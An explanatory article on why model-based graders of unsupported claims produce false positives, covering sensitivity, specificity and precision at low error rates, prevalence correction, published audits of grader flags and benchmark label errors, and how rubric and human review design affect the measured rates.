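# False positives in model-based graders of unsupported claims, and how rubric design can reduce them

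## What does a grader of unsupported claims do, and why does a small false positive rate matter?

Large language models often write answers based on a supplied text, such as an article to summarise or a page of search results. The answers may contain statements that the text does not support, usually called hallucinations. Human readers can find these, but slowly, so developers commonly use a second language model to check for them. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge".

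A grader is a language model, or a smaller trained classifier, that decides whether a source supports the claims in an answer. Its rubric is its written instructions, which may include definitions, examples and exclusions (sentences that name something the grader must not flag). The grader flags a claim when it judges the claim unsupported. Graders miss some unsupported claims, and they also flag some claims that have nothing wrong with them, such as a rewording or an obvious inference. A person can overrule these false positives, but they still matter because most claims in a good model's answers are fine, and a small error rate on a very large number of claims can produce more false positives than there are real errors.

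### From an answer to a score

An invented example shows the steps. Suppose the source is this notice about a ferry:

> The Velsund ferry carried 412,000 passengers in 2023 and 371,000 in 2024. Every passenger paid a flat fare of €5 in both years. In spring 2024 the operator halted the service for eleven weeks to replace the ferry's diesel engines with electric motors. The passenger figures are from page 12 of Velsund Ferries' Annual Report 2024.

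Someone asks a model how the ferry did in 2024, and the model writes five sentences:

> The ferry did not run for eleven weeks in spring 2024, while the operator swapped its diesel engines for electric motors. Fare income fell that year. The passenger figures come from the operator's annual report (VF-AR24:12). Diesel engines ignite their fuel by compression, without a spark. In 2024 the ferry carried 317,000 people.

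The grader first splits the answer into claims, which are the smallest statements that get their own verdicts. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "Income from fares fell that year" becomes "Income from fares on the Velsund ferry was lower in 2024 than in 2023". Current models do this well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors checked 410 claims that a model had split out of 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and the model had left out three claims.

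Splitting still affects the result. The sentence about the engine swap could count as one claim or two (the ferry stopped for eleven weeks; the operator changed the engines), and *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that different counts give different scores for the same text. The paper also warns of a worse case, in which the splitter changes the claim. If it turned 317,000 into 371,000, it would remove the one real error in the ferry answer before anyone checked it.

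The grader then gathers evidence. It can read all of a four-sentence notice, but it has to search a long document or the open web. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several tools for this. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) sends web queries for every individual fact. VeriScore extracts only the claims that a search could verify, and VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and verify in roughly a single pass. FaStFact collects longer stretches of each document, because short snippets can lack the evidence needed for a verdict. Missing evidence leads directly to false alarms. For example, a grader that retrieves the passenger numbers but misses the line about the flat fare has no grounds for accepting that fare income fell.

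Then the grader compares each claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. Some graders choose between two labels and others have more. The pipeline in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual), and only the first counts as support. A correct grader would reach these verdicts on the ferry answer:

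| Claim in the answer | Relation to the notice | Checked against the notice | Checked against the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service for eleven weeks during the engine swap | Paraphrase | Supported | True |
| Income from fares fell | Inference: same fare, fewer passengers | Supported | True |
| Figures come from the annual report (VF-AR24:12) | Genuine citation, abbreviated | Supported | True |
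| Diesel engines ignite fuel by compression | Absent from the notice | Unsupported | True |
| 317,000 passengers in 2024 | Conflicts with 371,000 | Unsupported | False |

Finally, the grader combines the verdicts into a score. One common choice is the share of supported claims, here three out of five, or 60%. (If the engine sentence were split in two, it would be four out of six, or 67%.) Another is a single verdict on the whole answer, where the answer fails if any claim fails.

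Some graders read the whole answer instead of splitting it into claims. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs on four sets of human-labelled summaries, and neither was consistently better. HHEM-2.1, a small trained classifier, averaged 67.1% claim by claim and 65.8% on whole summaries. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% claim by claim and 77.4% on whole summaries, but its prompts differed between the two designs, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

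### Unsupported, contradicted, untrue

The diesel sentence gets different verdicts in the last two columns of the table because it is true but the notice does not contain it. Whether flagging it is a mistake depends on what the grader is for.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states the two standards formally. For a reference text R and a claim c in the answer, R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, R ⊭ c means that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R conflicts with c.

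- Faithfulness: the answer fails if it contains any claim c with R ⊭ c.
- Factual correctness: the answer fails if it contains any claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

Contradicted claims are only one kind of unsupported claim. Faithfulness and factual correctness give the same result for the 317,000 passengers, but a correct answer that adds a true detail from another source fails on faithfulness and passes on factual correctness.

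Confusing the two standards leads to false positives. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness and compared their labels with automatic ones. Methods that checked for something close to strict faithfulness erred mostly by flagging answers that the human annotators had passed. For most pairings of grader and answering model, asking the grader about factual correctness brought its verdicts closer to the human labels. Some apparent grader errors therefore arise because the grader and the annotators applied different standards. Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to question answering with short reference answers, and note that faithfulness to the source is often exactly what one wants in summarisation.

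FaithBench, one of the sets that Tamber and colleagues used, has a separate label for statements like the diesel one. Its annotators marked a hallucination "unwanted" if it was contradicted or unsupported, "benign" if world knowledge supported it but the article did not contain it, and "questionable" if they could not tell. A grader that Tamber and colleagues built from annotated examples flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst problem was benign. Whether those flags are correct depends on whether the rubric was meant to catch such additions.

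A claim is unsupported if the source neither states nor implies it, even if it is true. A false positive is a flag on a claim that the source supports, or on something the rubric was not meant to catch.

### The two errors and their names

Suppose a model's answers contain 1,000 claims, 20 of them unsupported. A grader catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
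|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Supported claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The 49 supported claims that the grader flags are false positives, and the 2 unsupported claims it does not flag are misses, or false negatives. Sensitivity, which some papers call recall or detection rate, is the share of unsupported claims that the grader flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of supported claims that the grader does not flag, here 931 out of 980, or 95%, and the false positive rate is the remaining 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 18 out of 67, or 27%.

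Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single row of the table, so they do not depend on how common unsupported claims are. Precision does, because it combines counts from both rows.

Every grader also has a threshold, the level of doubt at which it flags a claim. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes the grader to miss more unsupported claims. If a higher threshold gave the same grader a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, it would miss 6 unsupported claims instead of 2, and its false positives would drop from 49 to about 10. A grader's discrimination is how well it separates supported from unsupported claims, regardless of where the threshold is set. Improving discrimination can reduce both errors at once.

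To fill in such a table for a real grader, someone has to know the truth about each claim. In practice, they rely on reference labels, which are usually human judgements and contain errors.

Papers differ in which outcome they count as positive, so it helps to check the definition when reading the literature. In the table above, a flag is positive. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges of solutions to maths and reasoning problems, a false positive is a wrong solution that the judge accepts. These make up about 60 to 65% of the errors of its three best judges. The paper therefore finds that those judges are too lenient, but someone who skims it could conclude that they are too harsh. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also treat "correct" as the positive class, so their sensitivity is the specificity in the table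 above, and their specificity is its sensitivity.

### What rare errors do to the numbers

The share of claims that a grader flags combines correct flags with false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

With a true rate of 2%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, this gives 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067. The grader reports 6.7%, more than three times the truth. The same grader does much better on worse material:

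| True rate of unsupported claims | Observed rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 4% | 8.4% | 43% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 92% |

False positives also distort comparisons between models. If one model's true rate of unsupported claims is 4% and another's is 2%, the measured rates are 8.4% and 6.7%, so the first model appears to make them only 1.25 times as often instead of twice as often. The ratio shrinks because false positives add about 5 percentage points to both figures. When the true rate is above one third, this grader underestimates it, because misses outnumber false positives.

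When unsupported claims are rare, raising a grader's sensitivity barely improves its precision. If 2% of claims are unsupported, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a precision of 27%. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase precision to 29%, while raising specificity to 99% instead would increase it to 65%.

Real graders can be far from 95%. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested language models on bibliography entries, some genuine and some with invented or altered details. GPT-5.1, with no access to a database, caught 83.7% of the bad entries and flagged 41.1% of the good ones. About 71% of its flags were correct in the test set, where 54% of the entries were bad. If only 2% of entries were bad, the same rates would make 4% of its flags correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught under half of the bad entries but flagged only 5.0% of the good ones, so 16% of its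 flags would be correct if 2% of entries were bad. Kim and colleagues conclude that the false positive rate determines whether such a checker is usable, because it determines how much human review is needed.

A grader's precision figure therefore applies only to the kind of material it was measured on. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that hallucination rates differed 37-fold between three subject areas. The models were very small, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so the spread may differ for stronger ones. But a team that checks its grader on one kind of question and deploys it on another should expect a different share of the grader's flags to be wrong, even if the grader behaves the same way on both.

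### False positives add up over a long answer

When one flag is enough to fail a whole answer, longer answers are more likely to be failed by mistake. If a grader has a false positive rate of 1% per claim and its errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims, all supported, has a 0.99^20, or 82%, chance of passing. The grader would therefore fail 18% of such answers. With a false positive rate of 5% per claim, it would fail 64%.

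The 15 answers in the splitting check described earlier averaged about 27 claims each, so a 20-claim answer is not unusual. At 27 claims, a grader with a 1% false positive rate per claim fails 24% of good answers, and at 40 claims it fails 33%. A model that writes long answers will therefore look less reliable on this measure than one that writes short answers, even if neither makes anything up. To fail fewer than 5% of good 20-claim answers, the grader would need a false positive rate of about 0.26% per claim.

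The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is a simplification. A grader that wrongly flags one citation because of its format will probably flag every citation in that answer. When errors cluster like this, they affect fewer answers, so the share of good answers that fail is lower than calculated. But the good answers that do fail get several flags each, which can make them look convincingly bad.

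### Correcting the observed rate

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, one can run the formula backwards. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the result in 1978, for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the two models above, (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 gives back 2%, and (0.084 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 gives back 4%. The correction fixes only the overall rate, so we still don't know which 18 of the 67 flags are correct.

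Several groups have applied it to model graders. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in a few lines from the observed-rate equation. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the equation to convert a tolerable failure rate into a limit on the share of outputs flagged. With the grader error rates used here, a tolerable failure rate of 2% gives a limit of 6.7%.

Lee and colleagues worked out how much confidence the corrected figure deserves. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the grader have labelled, and carry the uncertainty of those estimates through to the result. With a flag as the positive outcome, their approximate variance for the corrected rate t is

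[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

where p is the observed rate over n graded claims, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims in the calibration set. In a test on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, their 95% intervals contained the true value 95 to 99% of the time.

The formula gives imprecise estimates when the true rate is low. With a true rate of 2%, the usual 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, an unlimited number of graded claims, and 200 hand-labelled claims of each type, the estimate is 2%, plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity term, because any error in the estimated specificity affects the 98% of claims that are supported. Reducing the margin to one point would take roughly 2,400 hand-labelled supported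 claims, which is more than most teams label.

This problem occurs in published work. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often language models recommend products, films or businesses that are missing from a catalogue. For the film catalogue, he had only three hand-labelled items that were truly missing, and the correction pushed the rates for three of the four models below zero. He kept the uncorrected rates as his main result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model that decides whether two peer-review comments make a similar point, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The paper sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%, since false positives alone would account for that much.

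The correction formula cannot give a useful estimate when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a commercial transaction agent in which the automatic judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected rate was zero or less whatever specificity one assumed. The same paper warns against combining a sensitivity measured per type of fault with an observed rate counted per turn of conversation. Likewise, a specificity measured on whole answers should not go into a formula for single claims.

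### When one model's style draws more false positives

All of this assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on everything it reads. Suppose instead that two models have an equal true rate of 2%, and the grader catches 90% of the unsupported claims from both. One model paraphrases freely and abbreviates its citations, and the grader wrongly flags 8% of its supported claims. The other keeps close to the source's wording and draws 3%. The observed rates are then

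- 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.08 = 9.6%
- 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7%

One model appears to make unsupported claims twice as often as the other, but the difference comes entirely from style. Such false positives can even rank the models in the wrong order. If the plainer model truly made unsupported claims 5% of the time, its observed rate would be about 7.4%, still below the 9.6% observed for the other model, whose true rate is only 2%.

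Correcting both models with one pooled specificity widens the gap between them from 4.9 points to 5.8. Using the average false positive rate of 5.5%, the formula returns 4.9% for the free paraphraser and −0.9% for the plain writer. Correcting each model with its own specificity returns the correct rate of 2% for both.

A grader can hide real progress if the rate at which it wrongly fails good outputs differs by a few points between two versions of a system. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through an example in which a new version raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. The judge wrongly fails 10% of the old version's good outputs and 13% of the new version's. As a result, the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points even though the true rate rose by 2.

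Lee and colleagues are more optimistic than later researchers that graders behave similarly across models. Their correction allows the calibration and test sets to have different true rates, as long as the grader's behaviour depends only on whether the item is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that condition on two models that answered questions from a standard knowledge benchmark. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, placed Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared calibration widened that apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

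Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each model compared, along with the difference between the models' values. That would have revealed the problem in the biology case, where J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. It helps less when unsupported claims are rare. The two invented ferry writers have J values of 0.82 and 0.87, and this gap of 0.05 is enough to double the reported rate. Fiedler's intervals for such differences were at least 0.22 wide, far too wide to detect it.

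Labelling a sample of each model's own answers by hand is more robust. Fiedler got the best results from PPI++, a method that starts from the rate people found in such a sample and uses the grader's verdicts only to adjust it. In biology, it put the right model ahead but overestimated the lead, at about 14 points. PPI++ also needs new labels for every model, and Lee and colleagues show that estimators of this kind become biased if the labelled sample has a different true rate from the test material.

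The labels also need care, because they can count a correct flag as a false positive. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted false statements in source passages, had three models answer from the altered text, and had the same models grade the answers against the originals. With GPT as the grader, precision was 94.0% on GPT's answers and 77.9% on Grok's, but this gap may reflect the labels rather than more false alarms on Grok's answers. Most of the apparent false positives, across all the graders, were on answers that refused or reported conflicting evidence, and Grok refused far more often than GPT. People reviewed 25 of the apparent false positives and found no genuine false alarms. Most were real errors other than the planted one, which the labels were not designed to record. Specificity computed from these labels would be too low, probably most of all for Grok.

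## How often are flags wrong when people check them?

The most direct way to measure a grader's precision is to have people check every flag, but researchers rarely do this because it takes so much expert time. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked all 606 flags that a grader raised on answers about heart disease, and slightly under half marked real errors. By contrast, in the review by Selvam and Ghosh described earlier, none of the 25 apparent false positives was clearly a false alarm. The difference comes partly from the graders and partly from what each team counted as a correct flag.

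### An audit of 606 flags

Masimov and colleagues wrote 160 questions about four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. Of these, 100 are based on patient cases from published reports, and the other 60 ask for facts such as thresholds. A practising internist reviewed and approved them all. Guidelines suit this kind of test because they consist largely of graded recommendations and numerical cut-offs, so a person can often check a claim against a single row of a table.

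The system under test works in a loop that researchers call "verify-and-revise":

1. GPT-5.4 answers the question from memory, in six or seven sentences and without hedging.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, splits the answer into claims and sets aside those about the individual patient, which no general guideline could confirm.
3. A search finds five guideline passages for each remaining claim.
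4. GPT-4.1-mini reads the passages and labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, and the new answer goes back to step 2, for up to three rounds of rewriting.

A flag in this study is a verdict of "refuted". Masimov and colleagues ran every question three times with each of four retrieval set-ups, and the first round of checking produced 606 flags. Many of these fell on the same claim in different runs. Merging the repeats leaves 160 distinct claims, which only by coincidence equals the number of questions. The audit sorted them into four classes:

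| Class | Meaning | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 (47%) | 59 (37%) |
| Verifier error | The claim is consistent with the guideline | 235 (39%) | 75 (47%) |
| Cross-source | Another source bears the claim out, and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 (8%) | 18 (11%) |
| Version mismatch | The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 (6%) | 8 (5%) |

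Precision was between 44.7% and 50.6%, depending on the retrieval set-up. It was 37% when each distinct claim was counted once, because the grader flagged real errors 4.8 times each on average and wrongly refuted claims only 3.1 times. A team that merges duplicate flags before reviewing them would therefore measure lower precision than a team that counts every flag.

The flags in the two small classes are also debatable. If the grader is meant to check answers against one particular version of a guideline, it is right to flag a claim that follows another version, and precision rises to 53%. The cross-source claims are harder to classify. The guideline does not contain them, so a grader of unsupported claims should flag them. But the study's prompt reserved "refuted" for claims that a passage clearly contradicts and "unverifiable" for the rest, so the grader broke its instructions by marking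 these claims "refuted". Counting these flags as correct too would raise precision to 61%.

Most of the real errors were close to correct, which helps explain why the task was hard for the grader. Of the 59 distinct errors, 25 had a wrong number and 14 got the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six cited part of a guideline for something it did not contain. To tell such errors from correct claims, the grader has to match units, wording and patient groups across five short passages. A threshold for a neighbouring group of patients can easily look like a contradiction.

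Precision was low even though the grader rarely flagged a correct claim. It accepted 14,274 claims. The internist reviewed 100 of them without seeing any model's verdict and found five wrong. After weighting for how they drew the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. If the accepted and flagged claims come from the same round of checking, the grader flagged only about 2% of the correct claims. But correct claims were so common that those flags still outnumbered the real errors it caught.

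The study's figures have several limitations. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, and a stronger grader might do better. A grader told to flag everything unsupported would also have flagged many of the claims that this one called unverifiable, and the effect on precision is unknown. The internist reviewed only the 62 distinct claims that were candidate true hallucinations, and moved three of them to the cross-source class. No clinician confirmed the 235 flags that the audit classed as verifier errors. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also refuted 113 of those claims, and if it was right about all of them, precision would be 66%.

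### What rewriting did to correct claims

In a system that only reports flags, a person can dismiss a false positive. A verify-and-revise system acts on it. Of the 75 distinct claims that the grader wrongly refuted, 15 ended up as errors:

| Outcome after rewriting | Wrongly refuted claims (75) | Real errors (59) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 38 |
| Weakened but defensible | 17 | 8 |
| Wrong because of the rewriting | 15 | 4 |
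| Kept unchanged | 12 | 1 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 8 | 6 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 5 | 2 |

The rewriting model receives the refuted claim and the grader's one-sentence reason, and is told to fix only that problem. If the claim was correct, there is no problem to fix. Suppose the grader in the ferry example wrongly refuted the claim that fare income fell. The rewriting model could change it to "fare income rose", which is false, or to "fare income may have changed", which is safe but tells the reader almost nothing. It could also keep the claim and get the same flag in the next round. All three occurred in the cardiology study.

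The final answers contained 76 flagged claims. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were real errors, including 17 that rewriting had introduced. A study that scored only the first drafts would have missed those 17 errors.

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system reduced the share of answers with a genuine error to 1.7%, or 32 of 1,920. That figure is too low, because it counts only the errors that the grader was still flagging at the end and omits those it accepted. From the internist's review, they estimate that the grader accepted about 450 errors, or roughly one for every four answers. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 95 to 963), but even its lower end is well above 32.

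### When an apparent false positive is a real error

Selvam and Ghosh planted a falsehood in the source passages, and their reference labels recorded only whether an answer had adopted it. GPT-5.4 was given the falsehood and assigned the labels. The graders were not given it and were asked to flag any factual error, so correctly flagging a different error counted as a false positive.

One question asked how recent changes at the SEC, the American securities regulator, had affected the reporting of operating leases. The planted falsehood was about the SEC's enforcement work. GPT's answer avoided it, but attributed the effects of ASC 842, a lease accounting rule, to the SEC. According to the passages, that rule came from the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Grok flagged the answer. The flag counted as a false positive under the label, but the human reviewer agreed with Grok.

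Of the 25 apparent false positives reviewed, 22 were real false positives. In two others, the label was wrong because the answer had adopted the planted falsehood. The last case was unclear.

False alarms may still exist even if none appear in 25 cases. If a share p of all apparent false positives were false alarms, the chance of drawing 25 cases without finding one would be (1 − p)^25, which falls to 5% when p is about 11%. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of cases and gives 12%, the bound that Selvam and Ghosh report. Counting the unclear case as a false alarm would raise the bound to about 18%.

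Both bounds assume a random sample, but the reviewed cases were not chosen that way. Selvam and Ghosh took up to 12 cases from each combination of answer type and outcome, shuffled the resulting 153, and reviewed 88. Refusals made up 130 of the 209 apparent false positives but only 8 of the 25 that were reviewed. None of those 8 was found to be a false alarm, which is compatible with a false alarm share of up to 31% among refusals. A single reviewer judged directly whether the grader had been right, and applied a strict standard to answers that refused or hedged. Selvam and Ghosh therefore use the review to explain the apparent false positives, not to estimate how common false alarms are.

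Still, the contrast with the cardiology audit is large. The three graders raised 1,348 flags on the main set of answers. If 12% of the 209 apparent false positives were genuine, 25 flags were false alarms, or about 2% of the total, compared with 53% in the cardiology study (39% on the most generous count). Several conditions favoured Selvam and Ghosh's graders. They were much stronger models than GPT-4.1-mini, and they read the original passages instead of five search results per claim. More than half of the answers also contained a planted error, which made a flag more likely to be right. The cardiology figure is the better guide for a cheap grader that checks mostly correct text, but neither figure should be applied to a different grader without new checks.

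### Errors in benchmark labels

Most published error rates for graders come from benchmarks, where the human labels already exist and nobody reviews each flag. Labels can be unreliable even when researchers plant the errors and so should know what is wrong with each item. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that a model asked to write a false answer may write a true one, and that the supposedly clean answers may contain natural mistakes. Planted errors can also be unrealistically easy to spot. A classifier that Chen and colleagues trained had an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 99.6% on a benchmark of planted errors and 66 to 69% on benchmarks of natural ones.

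Labels on natural errors depend on people noticing them. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each item pairs a document with a statement that the benchmark labels as supported or unsupported. Four language models graded the items, and at least one of them disagreed with the label on about 700. Three more model-based judges then examined the reasoning behind the dissenting verdicts and kept the 344 items where it seemed complete, coherent and sound. Two people reviewed each of those:

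| Finding | Items | Share of the 344 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark label was wrong | 117 | 34% |
| The item was ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% |

Graders are probably to blame for more than a fifth of their disagreements with human labels. The screening had already discarded about half of the disagreements because the reasoning looked poor, and the graders were probably wrong in many of those. Still, the label was wrong or debatable in at least 276 of about 700 disagreements, which is enough to distort a comparison between graders. When Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small trained grader, fell from second place to fifth. They warn against applying their overall figure, 16% wrong or ambiguous, to the full benchmarks, which they had filtered and rebalanced before the review.

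Many of the ambiguous items involve the kind of harmless difference that leads to disputed flags. In one, the document uses both "United" and "Red Devils". A grader that links both names to Manchester United will accept a statement that an annotator without that knowledge might reject. Other items involve rounding, such as a statement that gives 1,000 where the document has 1,000.3. The two reviewers spent about four minutes on each item but agreed on only 52.4% of them in the first round, so the right answer was often not obvious.

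Label errors can make a grader look too lenient or too strict. After Seo and colleagues corrected labels and removed ambiguous items, the number of items labelled as supported still rose by more than 20. Most of the corrections must therefore have changed "unsupported" to "supported". Graders that accepted those statements had been right, but their verdicts counted as misses under the old labels.

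Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, found that human reviewers upheld most of the flags that counted as false positives under the benchmarks' original labels. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade news summaries from two benchmarks, and two people then reviewed 141 summaries on which the models and the label did not all agree. One or both models had flagged 78 summaries that were labelled consistent with the article, and the reviewers upheld the flag in 72 cases. They sided with the model much less often when it had passed a summary labelled inconsistent, doing so in 28 of 63 cases.

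The original annotators may have overlooked errors that the models caught, but the review procedure also favoured upholding flags. The reviewers saw the original label and each model's reasons, including the exact words it flagged, and they used their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, they took a vote in which the two models' verdicts counted as two of the five votes. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the models' reasons can influence reviewers. Without a comparison group that did not see those reasons, we cannot tell how many of the 72 flags would have been upheld.

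Labels added under a stricter standard can also look like corrections of earlier errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels of RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on supplied text, with a refined version. The two differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of these the original annotators had marked nothing. Some of the newly marked passages contain clear mistakes in numbers, while 621 of the 3,540, or 18%, fall under "inference stated as fact". Whether those are errors depends on how much inference the rubric allows. A grader that permits obvious inferences would score worse on the refined labels even if the grader itself had not changed.

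Experts also make many mistakes when they check claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026) tested specialists with PhD-level knowledge on claims from long research reports, using a hidden set of claims with established answers. Working without assistance, they were right 60.8% of the time. Huang then let people dispute labels by submitting evidence, and an expert decided whether to change each disputed label. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden set was 90.9%. Specialists were much better at weighing evidence they were given than at finding it themselves.

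### How OpenAI checked its own grader

Developers also use graders to measure the hallucination rates they publish with new models. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a grader model with web access searched for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements, reports that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people had, and took this as grounds for confidence in the grader.

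The remaining 25% is large compared with the rates the grader produced. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the same system card, shows incorrect claim rates of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, 9.6% for gpt-5-main, 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o.

The validation sample probably contained far more flagged claims than ordinary traffic does, which would make sense for a test of flags. If so, the 75% agreement does not measure how often the grader flags a correct claim in ordinary use. The numbers are hard to reconcile if the sample resembled ordinary traffic, because the grader would then have flagged at most about 13% of the claims. Assuming yes-or-no verdicts, disagreement could reach 25% only if people also flagged claims the grader had passed, making up at least 12% of the sample.

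OpenAI does not explain how it chose the claims or report the grader's sensitivity, specificity or precision. Inspecting only the disagreements also misses any errors that the people and the grader shared. As in the earlier example with invented models, false positives would make gpt-5-thinking's reported 65% advantage over o3 too small if the grader treated both models' writing alike, but OpenAI's agreement figure does not show whether it did.

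For its tests on public question sets, OpenAI used a different grader, o3 with a browsing tool, which could mark each claim true, false or unsure. The system card gives no agreement figure for this grader alongside the results.

### Settling a disputed flag

Many of the disputes above would have been easier to resolve if the label had come with the exact question that it answered. The same flag can be right under one question and wrong under another:

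| Flagged claim | Does the source contradict it? | Does the source fail to support it? | Does it repeat the planted error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct medical claim that the guideline does not contain | No, flag wrong | Yes, flag right | Not applicable |
| A lease rule credited to the wrong body | Yes, flag right | Yes, flag right | No, flag wrong |
| A paraphrase of the source | No, flag wrong | No, flag wrong | No, flag wrong |

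Reviewers should judge claims by the same criterion as the grader's rubric. If existing labels use a narrower criterion, as Selvam and Ghosh's did, reviewers have to check the apparent false positives before using those labels to calculate specificity. Criteria can also differ within a single study. Masimov and colleagues' audit checked whether flagged claims contradicted the guideline, while the internist checked whether accepted claims were clinically correct. A claim that follows an outdated guideline could pass the first check and fail the second, so a sensitivity or specificity that combines the two reviews is only approximate.

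Reviewers should also make their first decision without seeing the grader's verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers' labels drifted towards a language model's suggestions in a deliberately ambiguous task, though specialists may be less easily swayed. The review sheet should mix flagged and unflagged claims, because if it contains only flagged ones, reviewers can guess the verdict even when it is hidden.

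Blind review has a drawback, since Huang's specialists did poorly when they had to find the evidence on their own. A two-step review can combine the benefits of judging blind and seeing the evidence. The reviewer first decides from the claim and the source alone and records the answer. The reviewer then sees the passage the grader relied on and may change the answer, giving a written reason. The number of changes shows how much the evidence mattered, and anyone can later check whether the changes were justified.

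Some disputes have no clear answer. In *PremiseCheck* (2026), a study of fact-checking for peer reviews, two authors sorted 178 disputed review comments into factual errors, matters of judgement and unclear cases. They worked alone, in different random orders, and without seeing the label that GPT-5.5 had assigned. They disagreed on 38 comments, and 21 of these disagreements involved the unclear class. With only two classes, they would have had to guess on such comments, and the guesses would have looked like firm labels. A report can instead give precision as a range, by counting unclear flags first as wrong and then as correct. If 60 of 100 flags are right, 25 wrong and 15 unclear, precision lies between 60% and 75%.

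The sample must also include unflagged claims, because a review of flags alone cannot reveal missed errors. Selvam and Ghosh's reviewer found no errors in 31 answers that both the label and the grader had passed, but by the rule of three, up to about 10% of such answers could still contain errors. For the cardiology system, the internist found five wrong claims among 100 unflagged ones. At the central estimate of 450 missed errors, the grader caught only about 39% of the errors in the first drafts. More than half of its flags were also wrong.

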